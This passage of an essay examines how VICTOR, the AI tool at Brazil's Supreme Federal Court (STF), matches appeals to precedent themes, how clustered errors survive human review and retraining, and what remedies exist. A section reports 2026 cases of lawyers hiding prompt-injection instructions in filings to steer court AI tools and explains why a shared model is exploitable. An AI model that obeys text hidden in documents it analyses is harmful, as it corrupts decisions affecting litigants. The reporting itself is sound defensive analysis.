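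The gaps between judges are even wider in asylum cases. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one immigration judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York City, rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. These judges had the highest and lowest rates in each court, and their caseloads may have differed.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) adjusted for several characteristics of cases and judges, using data from May 2007 through fiscal year 2014. It estimated that a typical applicant's chance of being granted asylum would still vary between courts by 29 percentage points in affirmative cases, where people apply on their own initiative, and by 38 points in defensive cases, where people apply to avoid deportation. Differences that GAO didn't measure may explain some of the remaining variation, but they are unlikely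 to explain all of it.

None of these studies measures error directly, because nobody has a list of the right answers. But if two judges give opposite answers in the same case and the law allows only one answer, at least one of the judges is wrong.

A model can cluster errors that clerks would scatter. Suppose ten clerks share 10,000 appeals at random, the appeals come in ten equally common kinds, and each clerk always misplaces one kind, which is different for each clerk. Each clerk makes about 100 errors, so there are about 1,000 in total, with about 100 in every kind. If a model with one clerk's habits sorts all the appeals instead, the total is still 1,000, but all the errors fall on one kind of appeal.

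The example makes people look more independent than they are. Clerks in the same court use the same manual, attend the same training and ask the same supervisor when they are unsure. If the manual's rule is to put every public-pay claim under one theme, all ten will misplace the nurse's appeal.

Judges who decide cases separately can also shift in the same direction. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 US immigration judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. A denial isn't necessarily an error, and TRAC lists changes in policy and in the mix of cases among the things that affect denial rates.

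Kohli offers a rough comparison of people and models on a much simpler task, judging how two short texts relate. Depending on the dataset, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, and nine models to between 2.2 and 2.5. By the effective-number formula, these figures imply an average correlation between errors of about 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models.

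However, the "correct" answer in this test was the one most people gave, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct. The test therefore can't detect the errors that a shared manual would produce, and it probably makes people look more independent than they are.

### When consistency helps

The best argument for a single model is that it treats like cases alike. An asylum seeker's chances should not depend on which judge gets the file. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms can also reduce biases from mental shortcuts, though they can encode discrimination from their training data. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, add that algorithms should be compared with the existing human process, not a perfect one. By that standard, a model with clustered errors can still be an improvement.

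Equal treatment requires the model to group cases by the facts that matter in law. If it groups nurses who have an enacted raise with nurses who have no enacted raise, it treats legally different cases as the same.

The practical advantage, that one correction can repair a whole class of cases, depends on several conditions:

- **Somebody notices the error.** This is harder when all similar cases end the same way.
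- **The court can find the affected cases.** It needs to know which version of the model sorted each appeal and what the model suggested.
- **The cases are still open.** If a nurse's refusal has become final, correcting the model helps only the next nurse.
- **The repair doesn't cause new errors.** Retraining can change the model's answers on other kinds of appeal as well, so the court has to test those again.

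How likely the court is to notice an error can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Suppose clerks would misclassify 12% of 10,000 appeals, with the errors scattered, and later review would correct 30% of those errors. About 840 of the 1,200 errors would remain. Suppose a model would misclassify only 10%, but all 1,000 errors would be of one kind, so the court would correct either all of them or none. The model would leave fewer errors on average only if the court had more than a 16% chance of finding the fault. Even then, the court could still be left with all 1,000 errors.

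## How does a wrong suggestion become a court order?

At the STF, a theme suggested by VICTOR can affect an appeal only after an analyst checks it, staff in the court's presidency check the analyst's work, and the President signs the order. A wrong suggestion becomes an order only if all of them let it pass. They are more likely to do so if each person starts from the previous answer instead of reading the appeal afresh.

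### The route through the STF

The court built this workflow before VICTOR was part of it. Lira, Santos and Miranda described it in *Juízo de admissibilidade no Supremo Tribunal Federal* in 2020, when all three worked for the court. Miranda continued the account in a 2025 dissertation, *Admissibilidade do recurso extraordinário no Supremo Tribunal Federal*. Both works present the project as a success, so they are better evidence of how it operates than of how often it fails.

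Suppose VICTOR wrongly suggests a theme on public servants' pay for the nurse whose raise the city council had already enacted. The appeal then goes through five steps:

1. An analyst fills in a form on basic requirements, such as deadlines and fees, and a second form on whether the appeal fits a theme. VICTOR's suggestion is attached to the second form.
2. If the analyst confirms the theme, the system produces a draft order from standard texts that the presidency's advisers have stored in it. This step uses fixed rules, not AI.
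3. A unit in the presidency re-examines the file and approves the draft.
4. The President signs the order, and the signature triggers publication.
5. The system sends the appeal back to the court of origin, whose president refuses it because the judgment already agrees with the thesis.

A third form is for appeals that the court of origin tried to block. It covers more specific questions, such as whether the appeal alleges a direct breach of the constitution and answers the reasons given for blocking it. According to Lira and colleagues, staff should turn to these questions only if no theme fits. A false match therefore puts the wrong number on the nurse's file and ends the analysis before the stage that requires the closest reading.

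The standard text also makes the mistake hard to notice. Once the analyst confirms the wrong theme, the draft cites a real thesis in wording the court has approved, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the draft with the nurse's appeal.

The process can be very fast. In September 2020, before VICTOR was in use, the court took one appeal, ARE 1286328, from receipt to release in the official gazette in a single day, and returned it on the next working day. Most appeals take longer. According to Miranda's figures for 2024, 37% of the appeals handled by the presidency left the court within 30 days and 80% within 90.

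### What has changed since 2020

In September 2020 the court moved the first analysis to a new secretariat for precedents and merged the presidency's two review units into one. Miranda reports that the steps stayed the same. VICTOR went into production at the end of that year. Of more than 1,400 themes, it covers about 30 according to one passage of the dissertation and about 40 according to another. Analysts therefore find most themes without its help, although the ones it covers are among the most common.

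The presidency's workload has also grown, from 28,669 appeals in 2017 to 52,294 in 2024, an increase of 82%. Miranda reports that it took on the extra work without more staff, so the court has relied on the workflow, not on more reviewers, to keep up. This doesn't prove that each appeal gets less attention, since the forms and standard drafts save a lot of time.

In December 2024 the court added MARIA, the text-generating tool. *Modelos de linguagem generativa e a prática decisória no STF* (Gonçalves, 2026) describes a related experiment by Porto, a fellow student at the University of Brasília, who used OpenAI models from 2024 to draft decisions in 15 appeals. Only one draft fully matched the court's own conclusion. The models are now outdated and Porto did not test MARIA, so the success rate is weak evidence about current tools. In three of the 15 cases, however, the model repeated the lower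 court's decision without examining it. This kind of failure is still relevant because a reviewer could easily mistake such a draft for a second opinion that confirms the first.

### How independent are the checks?

Before the redesign, staff in the court's judicial secretariat issued a certificate naming a theme or a procedural obstacle. The presidency's staff then analysed the appeal again from the beginning. Miranda describes this as exhausting for both sides and counts the reduction in repeated work among the project's achievements.

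The efficiency argument is hard to dispute, but a fresh analysis is also a good way to catch someone else's mistake. Reviewers in the presidency still re-examine the file, but they now receive it with completed forms and a finished draft, which may influence what they look for.

Suppose VICTOR makes 1,000 wrong suggestions and the analysts catch half of them, leaving 500 for the reviewers. If the reviewers catch half of those, 250 wrong orders reach the President. If the reviewers miss the same errors the analysts missed, all 500 do. The real figure could lie anywhere in between, and neither of the two works on this workflow measures it.

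The President's signature is unlikely to add much protection. Lira and colleagues report that the presidency issued about 74,872 decisions between September 2018 and August 2020. That is roughly 150 per working day. Even if the President spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each decision would get about three minutes. Most of the legal checking must therefore happen earlier.

Staff may also learn from experience to expect appeals to fail. The project began after the court found that it had left the lower court's decision in place in 99.4% of appeals against a refusal to send a case up. An analyst who treats such an appeal as routine will usually be right, which makes exceptions harder to notice.

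### Automation bias

Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that the CNJ, Brazil's judicial council, requires human review whenever courts use AI and forbids fully automated decisions. The value of this rule depends on how carefully people review. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can lead an analyst to accept a false match or to overlook a theme because VICTOR did not suggest it.

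Experiments on automation bias give mixed results, partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. Others compare wrong advice with correct advice, or advice with no advice. A study that compares machine and human advice can find no effect even if people follow bad advice very often, as long as they follow it equally often from both.

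Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reported the best-known null result among officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the third group consisted of civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted the prediction. They did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the experiments.

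This is good evidence against the idea that officials automatically defer to computers. It is weaker evidence about VICTOR, because the question at the STF is whether an analyst who sees a wrong theme does worse than one who sees no theme. The civil servants may also have been more cautious than usual, since they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

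A 2025 trial with doctors did find a large effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and asked them to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice without errors, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI. The sample was small and the task was medical, but comparing error-free advice with partly wrong advice is closer to the comparison that matters for VICTOR.

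Evidence from working courts is rarer. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail received an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases but not others. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. This shows that adding an algorithm to a human decision need not help, but not how often the judge accepted bad advice. A judge also has far more information at a bail hearing than a form provides.

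*'Just Like I Thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) may contain the finding most relevant to clustered errors. In its experiment, Dutch police officers tended to follow an AI recommendation when it agreed with their own intuition, and explaining the recommendation did not increase their trust in it. An analyst reviewing VICTOR's suggestions might likewise reject an absurd one, such as a tax theme for the nurse's appeal, but accept the theme on public pay because it was also the analyst's first thought. The review would then remove scattered, obvious errors and leave the plausible ones, which are the most likely to recur in every similar case.

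The workflow could strengthen this tendency, because an analyst who accepts a theme gets a finished draft, while one who rejects it has to look for another theme or continue to the remaining questions. This doesn't mean that analysts accept themes to save work. They are specialists, and they may have seen enough of VICTOR's mistakes to be wary of it. None of these experiments tested people who handle the same kinds of appeal every day, so the size of the effect at the STF is unknown.

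### What is not known about overrides

An *override* occurs when an analyst rejects VICTOR's suggestion. The court gave no override rate in its 2025 answers. Miranda notes that there appears to be no study of how effective the STF's AI tools are.

Lira and colleagues report that parties filed 6,884 internal challenges against the presidency's 74,872 decisions, a rate of 9.19%. This rate cannot substitute for an override rate because it covers decisions of all kinds, measures actions by parties rather than analysts, and comes from a period before VICTOR was in production. It is not an error rate either, because parties can challenge correct decisions and leave wrong ones unchallenged.

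Even a published override rate would not by itself show how accurate VICTOR is. If analysts rejected 5% of suggestions, VICTOR might be right 95% of the time, or it might be wrong more often and the analysts might be missing some of the errors. If the court's figure of about 90% accuracy means that 10% of suggestions are wrong, then at a 5% override rate at least half of the wrong suggestions would get through, and more if some of the rejected ones were correct. The overall rate would also hide a cluster of missed errors in one type of case. Analysts could catch every badly scanned appeal that VICTOR misreads and still accept every false match involving an enacted raise.

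Undisclosed use of other AI tools makes the human contribution even harder to measure. Miranda cites a voluntary CNJ survey in which about half of the judges and court staff who responded had used text-generating AI, at work or privately. Most users did not tell colleagues or superiors. A reviewer may therefore think a colleague reached a view independently when the colleague relied on a model.

### How errors can reinforce themselves

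A wrong match that nobody corrects becomes part of the court's records. If the court later trains a new model on those records, the model will treat the match as a correct example.

The effect can be large even if staff originally made the mistake only some of the time. In the earlier example, staff put 60% of enacted-raise appeals under the wrong theme, so the model gave that theme a score of 0.6 for every such appeal and always suggested it. Suppose analysts accept 900 of the suggestions in the next 1,000 appeals of this kind and reject 100. Now 90% of the new appeals have the wrong label, and a model trained on them would give the wrong theme a score of 0.9.

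Anyone who measured accuracy by comparing the suggestions with the analysts' final choices would see agreement rise from 60% to 90%, although every suggestion was wrong.

Whether the error survives retraining depends on the share of wrong suggestions that the analysts accept. Call this share *a*. If the court trains the new model only on the new labels, the score for these appeals will be about *a*, so the error continues if the analysts accept more than half of the wrong suggestions. If the old and new labels count equally, the score is:

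new score = (0.6 + *a*) ÷ 2

This is above the cut-off of 0.5 whenever *a* is above 0.4. Even if the analysts rejected 55% of the wrong suggestions, the new model would therefore still make the same mistake every time. A high enough rejection rate would teach the new model to stop suggesting the theme.

False matches also affect the number of cases recorded under each theme. If appeals that belong under a rare theme are recorded under a common one, the rare theme looks even rarer, and VICTOR may automatically switch it off.

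Past mistakes can also mislead people directly. An analyst who is unsure about the nurse's appeal might look up similar cases and find several hundred that the court returned under the pay theme. These would look like settled practice, even if the same misreading caused every return. A search tool that suggests the theme of the most similar past appeal would repeat the mistake.

We can only infer how much of this happens at the STF. The 2020 version of VICTOR learned from labels that people had given to past appeals, and the presidency's staff handled many possible matches, with 31,409 appeals going to its general repercussion unit in two years. But the court has not said whether it retrains VICTOR on themes that analysts accepted after seeing a suggestion. The closest evidence is a 2021 notice, quoted by Miranda, in which the court said that the structured data from the new workflow could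 make automation through machine learning possible. This shows that the court saw a use for the data, but not that a feedback loop exists.

### When the thesis leaves something out

A model can cause errors even when it matches an appeal to the right theme. The legal scholar Fausto de Morais uses the term *artificial hypernormatization* for what happens when a short thesis omits a decisive fact and courts apply it mechanically to later cases. The thesis then works as a broader rule than the judgment behind it.

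De Morais's example is RE 494.601, a case on ritual animal sacrifice that the STF decided in 2019. It concerned a Rio Grande do Sul state law that exempted religions of African origin from certain animal protection rules. The court upheld the law and declared in its thesis that an animal protection law may permit ritual sacrifice in these religions to protect religious freedom. Marco Aurélio, the justice who first reported on the case, had wanted to require that the animals not be mistreated and that their meat be eaten, but the thesis includes neither condition.

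Suppose a later case is about an accusation of cruelty during a ritual. A program that compares the appeal with the thesis will find the same religion, the same practice and the same kind of law, and may well propose a match. A lawyer who reads the whole judgment will see that the justices discussed the treatment of the animals, and can ask whether the ruling was meant to cover cruelty. It may have been, since the majority chose not to include the conditions. But somebody has to ask, and staff have little reason to when the workflow goes straight from a theme number to a standard order.

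The justices chose the words of such a thesis, so any drafting error is theirs, and a clerk with a list of theses could apply those words as mechanically as a model does. But some clerks would remember the original case or find the sentence odd, and their differing decisions might alert the court to a gap in the thesis, which would not happen with a model that sees only the sentence.

An F1 score would not reveal this type of error if the experts who label the test data also rely on the short thesis.

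### Hidden instructions in court filings

The errors described so far are accidental, but a party can also try to cause one. In 2026, Brazilian courts found filings that contained instructions to AI systems, written in text a human reader would not see. This technique, called *prompt injection*, can work because a language model may treat text in a document as a command instead of as material to analyse.

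Tavares describes cases in São Paulo, Pará, Minas Gerais and Paraíba. The São Paulo filing dated from 2025, but the judge did not ask the lawyer for an explanation until May 2026. In Minas Gerais, the opposing party's law firm found the hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal. The instruction in Pará asked an AI system to contest the filing only superficially, which would make sense if the target was not the court but the other side's lawyers, using AI to write their reply. On 20 May, the STJ opened an internal investigation into attempts to manipulate its own systems.

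The STF identified its first case in September 2026. It concerned a Black public servant in Minas Gerais who had lost a post after a dispute over racial quotas. According to Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026), the servant's lawyer had hidden two identical passages of more than 400 words in a filing, with arguments for the appeal and the desired outcome. Tribuna Hoje's *Cristiano Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that an AI tool built by the court's technology department detected the text. Justice Cristiano Zanin asked federal prosecutors to open an investigation and referred the lawyer to the bar association.

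*STF identifica primeira tentativa de fraude processual com IA* (Peixoto, 2026) reports that the case went to the court's First Panel. Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer two minimum wages, or R$3,242. The lawyer admitted hiding the text but said his client had not known about it. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. Zanin said he does not use AI in his analyses. Less than a week later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 for using the same technique in a case about the attacks of 8 January 2023, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026).

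Finding a hidden instruction in a file doesn't show that it influenced a decision. The 2020 version of VICTOR only weighed words, so it could not have followed an instruction, although extra words could have changed an appeal's score. Tools based on language models, such as MARIA, are more likely targets.

The larger problem is that any filer can exploit a weakness in a shared model. A lawyer who finds wording that misleads the court's model can use it in every appeal, whereas misleading one clerk helps only in the cases that reach that clerk. A firm that files thousands of appeals from a template can add the wording to all of them with almost no extra work, and others can copy it as soon as they learn of it.

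Such wording can be in plain view. Lawyers already choose their words to present a case favourably, and some may learn which phrases keep an appeal out of an unfavourable theme. A visible paragraph that happens to steer the model looks like ordinary legal writing, whereas a court can search for hidden text and has a clear reason to punish whoever put it there.

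## Would an appeal correct the mistake?

An appeal can correct a wrongly applied theme, but normally only in the case appealed, not in similar ones. In Brazil, the appellant usually has to persuade the same court that applied the theme. The high court that created the theme rarely hears arguments about whether it fits a particular case.

Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.105, de 16 de março de 2015*, 2015) contains the remedies. Congress has since changed them through Law 13.256 (reprinted in Senado Federal, *Encarte ao Código de Processo Civil e normas correlatas*, 2016) and the relevance law of August 2026.

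### What the nurse can do

Suppose the STF has wrongly matched the nurse's appeal to the theme on public servants' pay and returned it to the state court. The STF has generally refused to hear appeals against return orders, reasoning that such an order decides nothing and only passes the case to the court that will decide it. The nurse's lawyer can still ask the STF's President to withdraw the order, but cannot count on a ruling by a panel of justices.

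The president of the state court then has to deal with the appeal under article 1.030 of the Code. Who hears a challenge depends on the reason the president gives:

| Decision by the president of the court of origin | Who hears a challenge |
|---|---|
| Refuses the appeal because the judgment agrees with a thesis, or because the STF found no general repercussion | A panel of the same court |
| Suspends the appeal because the theme is still open | A panel of the same court |
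| Refuses the appeal for another reason, such as a missed deadline | The high court |

The nurse's appeal is refused because the judgment supposedly agrees with a thesis, so any challenge to that refusal stays in the state court. Article 1.042 lets appellants challenge other refusals directly in the high court in Brasília, but it excludes refusals based on a theme. An appellant who missed a deadline can therefore get a high court hearing more easily than one whose case the state court has misunderstood.

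The nurse can file an *internal appeal* under article 1.021 within 15 working days. The appeal has to answer the specific reasons for the refusal, so the lawyer should explain that the thesis concerns pay raises that no law has authorised, whereas the city council authorised the nurse's raise. The president can reconsider the refusal. Otherwise, the president presents the case to a panel of colleagues, who vote on it.

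The Code forbids rejecting an internal appeal merely by repeating the original reasons. This helps prevent boilerplate rejections, but a panel can still reach the same wrong conclusion and explain it in new words.

If the panel unanimously finds an internal appeal clearly inadmissible or unfounded, it can also fine the appellant 1% to 5% of the value of the case. On a claim for R$40,000, that is R$400 to R$2,000. Appellants must deposit the fine before they can appeal again, except for public bodies and people with free legal aid, who can pay at the end.

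A lawyer who chooses the wrong remedy can lose the chance to appeal. If the lawyer appeals to the high court instead of filing an internal appeal, Brazilian courts generally treat this as an inexcusable mistake, and by then the deadline for the internal appeal has usually passed. If the president refuses an appeal both because of a theme and for some other reason, the lawyer has to file two separate appeals against the same decision.

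### Requests for distinction

If the STF has not yet decided the theme, the president suspends the nurse's appeal. Article 1.037 offers a remedy well suited to a false match. The court must tell the parties about the suspension, and either party can ask for the case to continue by showing that it raises a different question. The other side has five days to respond.

If the appeal is still waiting in the court of origin, the request goes to the judge who wrote the judgment under appeal. That judge knows the file better than someone who has only seen a form, but the nurse is trying to overturn that judge's own ruling. If the judge rejects the request, the nurse can file an internal appeal.

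Article 1.037 applies only while a theme is open. Once the high court announces its thesis, the appellant has to argue the distinction in the internal appeal against the refusal. A party who benefits from delay also has no reason to request a distinction. If a model wrongly suspends 1,000 claims against a bank, the bank may notice the error before anyone else and keep quiet.

### Why the STJ and the STF treat complaints differently

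After losing the internal appeal, the nurse might file a *complaint* (*reclamação*), which asks a high court directly to enforce one of its own rulings. The two high courts disagree about whether to allow a complaint when a lower court misapplies a theme.

The disagreement comes from the 2016 law. Congress removed rulings in repetitive appeals from the Code's list of grounds for a complaint. However, another paragraph of the same article still bars complaints about such rulings "when the ordinary instances have not been exhausted", which seems to imply that such complaints are allowed afterwards. Tunkel's *The complaint (“reclamação”) and the changes brought by the Law nº 13.256/2016* compares how the two courts have dealt with the change.

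The STJ closed the route in 2020, in Rcl 36.476. It concluded that Congress had wanted to end these complaints to relieve the high courts. In its view, the STJ's job in a repetitive appeal is to interpret the federal statute once, and local courts then apply that interpretation to individual cases. Parties could still challenge the local courts' decisions through the internal appeal. The STJ held again in November 2022 that only the court of origin can correct how a repetitive theme is applied.

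The STF still allows this complaint, but only under strict conditions. The appellant must first exhaust the other remedies and then show that the lower court made a glaring error, which Brazilian lawyers call *teratologia*. The complaint must also be filed before the decision becomes final. In August 2022, the STF's First Panel rejected complaint Rcl 54.142 because it simply asked for a review of the lower court's view, and added that a complaint cannot replace an ordinary appeal.

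This test is poorly suited to catching the errors that a model is likely to repeat across cases. Analysts probably reject most of the glaring ones at the start. The STF is likely to see the plausible ones that get past them, such as the public-pay theme assigned to the nurse's appeal, as ordinary disagreements.

The current rules also produce some odd differences, and STJ's *Edição n. 277* (2026), a digest of the court's rulings on complaints, covers several. If a state small-claims panel departs from a repetitive ruling, the losing party can file a complaint with the state court, but a party who loses before a federal small-claims panel cannot file such a complaint with the STJ. Someone who relies on a ruling from a different procedure, used for important questions that do not arise in many cases, can go to the STJ without first exhausting other remedies. The chance of a hearing can therefore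 depend on which procedure produced the precedent.

### Caseload, finality and correction from below

The high courts have a serious argument that grouping cases saves little work if each one can come back for an individual check. If 5% of the 82,797 waiting cases that the STF's rulings released in the first half of 2025 had led to a complaint, the court would have received about 4,140 more cases, equal to 16% of the appeals it received in that period.

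Fernandes (2021) compares the STJ's complaint rulings from 2018 with those from 2019 and 2020, and suggests that the high number of cases drove the decision in Rcl 36.476. This means the STJ closed the route without having to show that internal appeals catch most misapplied themes, though it does not make the decision wrong, especially if Congress also aimed to reduce the caseload.

The other reason is finality. The party who won in the lower court also has an interest in the case ending, and if courts always provided one more remedy for every error, cases would never end.

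Critics reply that a court cannot maintain a system of binding precedents if it refuses to look at how other courts use them. Pertence, in *Ponto cego no sistema de precedentes*, calls the STJ's position a blind spot and contrasts it with the STF's. Other critics argue that new facts often show a thesis to be too broad or outdated, but the high court can only learn this if cases with such facts reach it.

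The objection is strongest for false matches. Under the Code, an appeal goes up to the high court if the state court rules against a thesis and stands by its ruling, but the state court's president blocks the appeal if the court applies the thesis too widely. The justices are therefore more likely to see cases where a court ruled against their thesis than cases where it applied the thesis too widely, to people like the nurse.

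After a case is final, the loser has up to two years to bring a separate action to set the judgment aside. Since 2016, the Code has expressly allowed this if the court relied on a repetitive ruling and ignored a relevant distinction. This may help some victims of a false match, though it is debatable whether the provision covers theses from general repercussion. The claimant also normally has to deposit 5% of the value of the case upfront, which makes the action unattractive for small claims.

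### What success rates can show

General appeal statistics are a poor guide to how often these challenges succeed. The STF's 2.6% reversal rate covers only appeals that the court of origin tried to block but that article 1.042 allowed to go up to the STF. It would not include refusals based on a theme, which normally stay in the court of origin.

The 9.19% rate of challenges to decisions by the STF's presidency does not help either, because it does not show how many challenges succeeded. A useful success rate would cover only challenges to the choice of theme and be calculated separately for each theme and each court.

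Even then, a low rate of accepted challenges would be as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the panels may share the model's mistake. A high rate is easier to interpret. If panels accept half of the challenges under one theme and 5% under the others, the court has good reason to check its other decisions under that theme.

### Detecting an error and repairing all of them

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 appeals to the wrong theme for the same reason, and analysts accept all of its suggestions. Only 5% of the appellants file a challenge, and each challenge has an independent 20% chance of success.

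There are then 50 challenges, and about 10 succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8^50 = 99.999%

Some judge in the appeal system will almost certainly recognise the error, but about 990 of the 1,000 errors will remain. Each successful challenge gives one person a new decision, and none of the remedies described so far requires the court to look for other appeals with the same fault. Australian tribunals likewise overturned individual debts under the Robodebt scheme while the scheme continued.

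The calculation assumes that the reviewing judges decide independently. If they instead share one view of the legal question, there is a 20% chance that all 50 challenges succeed and an 80% chance that none do. The expected number of corrections is still 10, but the chance of any correction falls from almost 100% to 20%.

The last row of the table also assumes that each successful challenge has a 10% chance of leading someone to search for similar cases and correct them all.

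| | Judges decide independently | Judges share one view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successful challenges | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one success | 99.999% | 20% |
| Errors left without a search | About 990 | 1,000 or 950 |
| Chance that a search repairs the whole class | 64% | 20% |

When judges are independent, the main problem is that one successful challenge may not lead the court to re-examine the rest of the class. If the court investigated every successful challenge, it would almost certainly find the fault. When judges share one view, no challenge succeeds four times out of five, so better follow-up would help little.

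Real courts probably fall between these extremes. The same panel may hear most internal appeals against a court president's refusals, and once it has rejected an argument, it is likely to cite that ruling in the next case. Judges may also share staff or an AI tool. But an error in the STF's model can send appeals back to courts all over Brazil. If five courts receive them, and each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing with the appellants, the chance that at least one corrects the error is 67%.

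That would be an advantage of leaving the review to the courts of origin. But a success in one state helps in others only if lawyers there learn of it, and a lawyer in Bahia may never hear about an unpublished ruling in Paraná.

Even when someone does make the connection, timing limits how much a successful challenge helps. Suppose the court issues the 1,000 wrong refusals at a steady 20 a week, and the first successful challenge comes after 30 weeks. By then, the court has issued 600. The deadline for an internal appeal is 15 working days, or about three weeks, so only about 60 of those can still be challenged. The deadline has passed for the other 540, except for the few already under challenge. Correcting the model then would prevent the remaining 400 errors, but the court would need a way to reopen the older cases as a group.

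### Who files the challenges

The example unrealistically treats every appellant as equally likely to object. Banks, insurers, tax authorities and the social security agency have thousands of cases, while most of their opponents have one. The legal scholar Marc Galanter called these two groups "repeat players" and "one-shotters" in 1974.

A one-time claimant sees a single refusal that cites a genuine thesis in approved language. Challenging it takes time and may bring a fine, so the lawyer may reasonably advise against it. A bank that receives 300 similar refusals can compare them, notice that the same fact is missing from each, and pay for a thorough challenge in the strongest case. It can file protective appeals in the others while it waits.

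As a result, clustered errors against large litigants are more likely to be discovered than equally large clusters against individuals. If the court uses successful challenges to decide which parts of its model to fix, it will tend to start with the errors that hurt banks and agencies. Without anyone intending it, the model could become more accurate overall but less accurate for individuals relative to everyone else.

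Organisations that represent many individuals can reduce the gap. If a union's lawyers handle 200 of the nurses' cases, they can see the pattern as easily as a bank can. Public defenders may be able to do the same. The Code allows public prosecutors, as well as the parties, to file complaints. But each of them needs to know about several cases with the same fault, and cases assigned to the wrong theme are hard to find when the refusals mention only a theme number.

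Who challenges the errors therefore matters more than what share of them is challenged. Fifty challenges by lawyers who have never met may win ten separate cases, while five by one well-informed union could reveal that the problem affects a thousand people.

### What the STJ's relevance filter changes

The relevance filter changes the purpose of an appeal to the STJ. Until September 2026, an appellant only had to argue that the lower court had misapplied a federal statute, according to Correio Braziliense. The appellant now has to show, in a separate section of the appeal, that the question is relevant. According to Frederico, the law requires the question to have economic, political, social or legal importance beyond the parties' interests. Mendes (2026), in *STJ*, reports that the filter should reduce the number of cases and let the court concentrate on binding theses.

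If a thousand appeals were misread in the same way, the error would clearly matter beyond the parties. But an appellant harmed by a false match usually cannot show that the other 999 exist, and a single misread appeal matters mainly to the person who filed it.

Claims above 500 minimum wages, or R$810,500 at the 2026 rate, are presumed relevant. This is more likely to help large litigants, since few individual pay or pension claims are worth that much. Relevance is also presumed when the lower court's judgment contradicts the STJ's dominant case law. That could help an appellant of any size, especially after a missed match, where the lower court failed to apply a thesis that fits. After a false match, the appellant first has to convince someone that the court applied the wrong thesis.

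Batista, in *O microssistema normativo da relevância da questão federal*, explains that under the law and the STJ's new internal rules, the ban on direct appeals now also covers refusals based on a relevance ruling, so challenges to those refusals stay in the court of origin too. If the STJ finds that a question lacks relevance, its decision cannot be appealed. A suspended appeal that a model has wrongly attached to that question would then fail automatically with the others, even if the question it actually raised was important.

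The reform may make correction easier in other respects. The law adds a ground for complaint that lets parties enforce a ruling made under the relevance procedure "in exceptional cases". Batista also reports that the internal rules turn existing repetitive themes into relevance themes unless the court decides otherwise. Together, these changes may reopen the route that the STJ closed in Rcl 36.476, including for old themes.

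How much this would help depends on what the STJ considers exceptional. If it adopts something like the STF's test for glaring errors, complaints about plausible false matches will still fail. It is also unclear whether enforcing a ruling includes stopping a court from applying it to the wrong case, or only making a court apply it to the right one. The rules penalize parties that file inadmissible complaints in bad faith, so lawyers may be reluctant to file when admissibility is uncertain.

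In the STJ's own screening, the presidency can reject an appeal if it lacks the section on relevance, if the court has already rejected the question, or if it raises the same question as an existing theme. When a party files an internal appeal against such a decision, the President can present it to a larger group of justices in an online session. One promising safeguard is that if a single justice objects, the President's vote no longer counts and another justice takes over the case.

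This rule lowers the number of people who have to notice a mistake. Suppose ten justices vote and each independently has a 5% chance of recognising that an appeal is in the wrong category. The chance that at least one objects is 40%, while a majority would almost never object. The advantage disappears if all ten rely on the same summary and it omits the decisive fact.

Summaries will become more important under the new rules, which require every appeal to the STJ to include one setting out the facts, legal grounds, requests and statutes involved. Batista expects the summaries to help staff identify and group appeals on the same question, and to serve as material for automated tools. A good summary could save an appeal like the nurse's by putting the enacted raise in the first paragraph, where a model and a hurried reader would both see it. If a lawyer leaves the raise out, perhaps because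 the firm uses a template, the same error could occur in every case the firm files.

Batista notes that the new rules do not yet specify how people will supervise AI-assisted screening, and regards such supervision as a condition for the system's legitimacy. The STJ received about 260,000 cases in the first half of 2026, so a lot will depend on how the presidency sorts them before any group of justices votes. The rules let a committee on precedents submit doubtful cases for distinction and start a review of a thesis. The court's smaller panels can still decide an appeal for the parties alone, without creating a precedent.

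## What happened when other single systems decided thousands of cases?

Three government systems outside Brazil, in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands, each repeated a single mistake in tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. In all three, the mistake continued after some of the people affected had won their appeals. A lawsuit over a fourth system, which the US insurer UnitedHealth uses for elderly patients, is still undecided.

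### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began in 2015 and reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

The false debts came from *income averaging*. Australia calculates these benefits by the fortnight, so a person's benefit depends on when they earned their money. Unless a person supplied better records, the scheme took their annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26, and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

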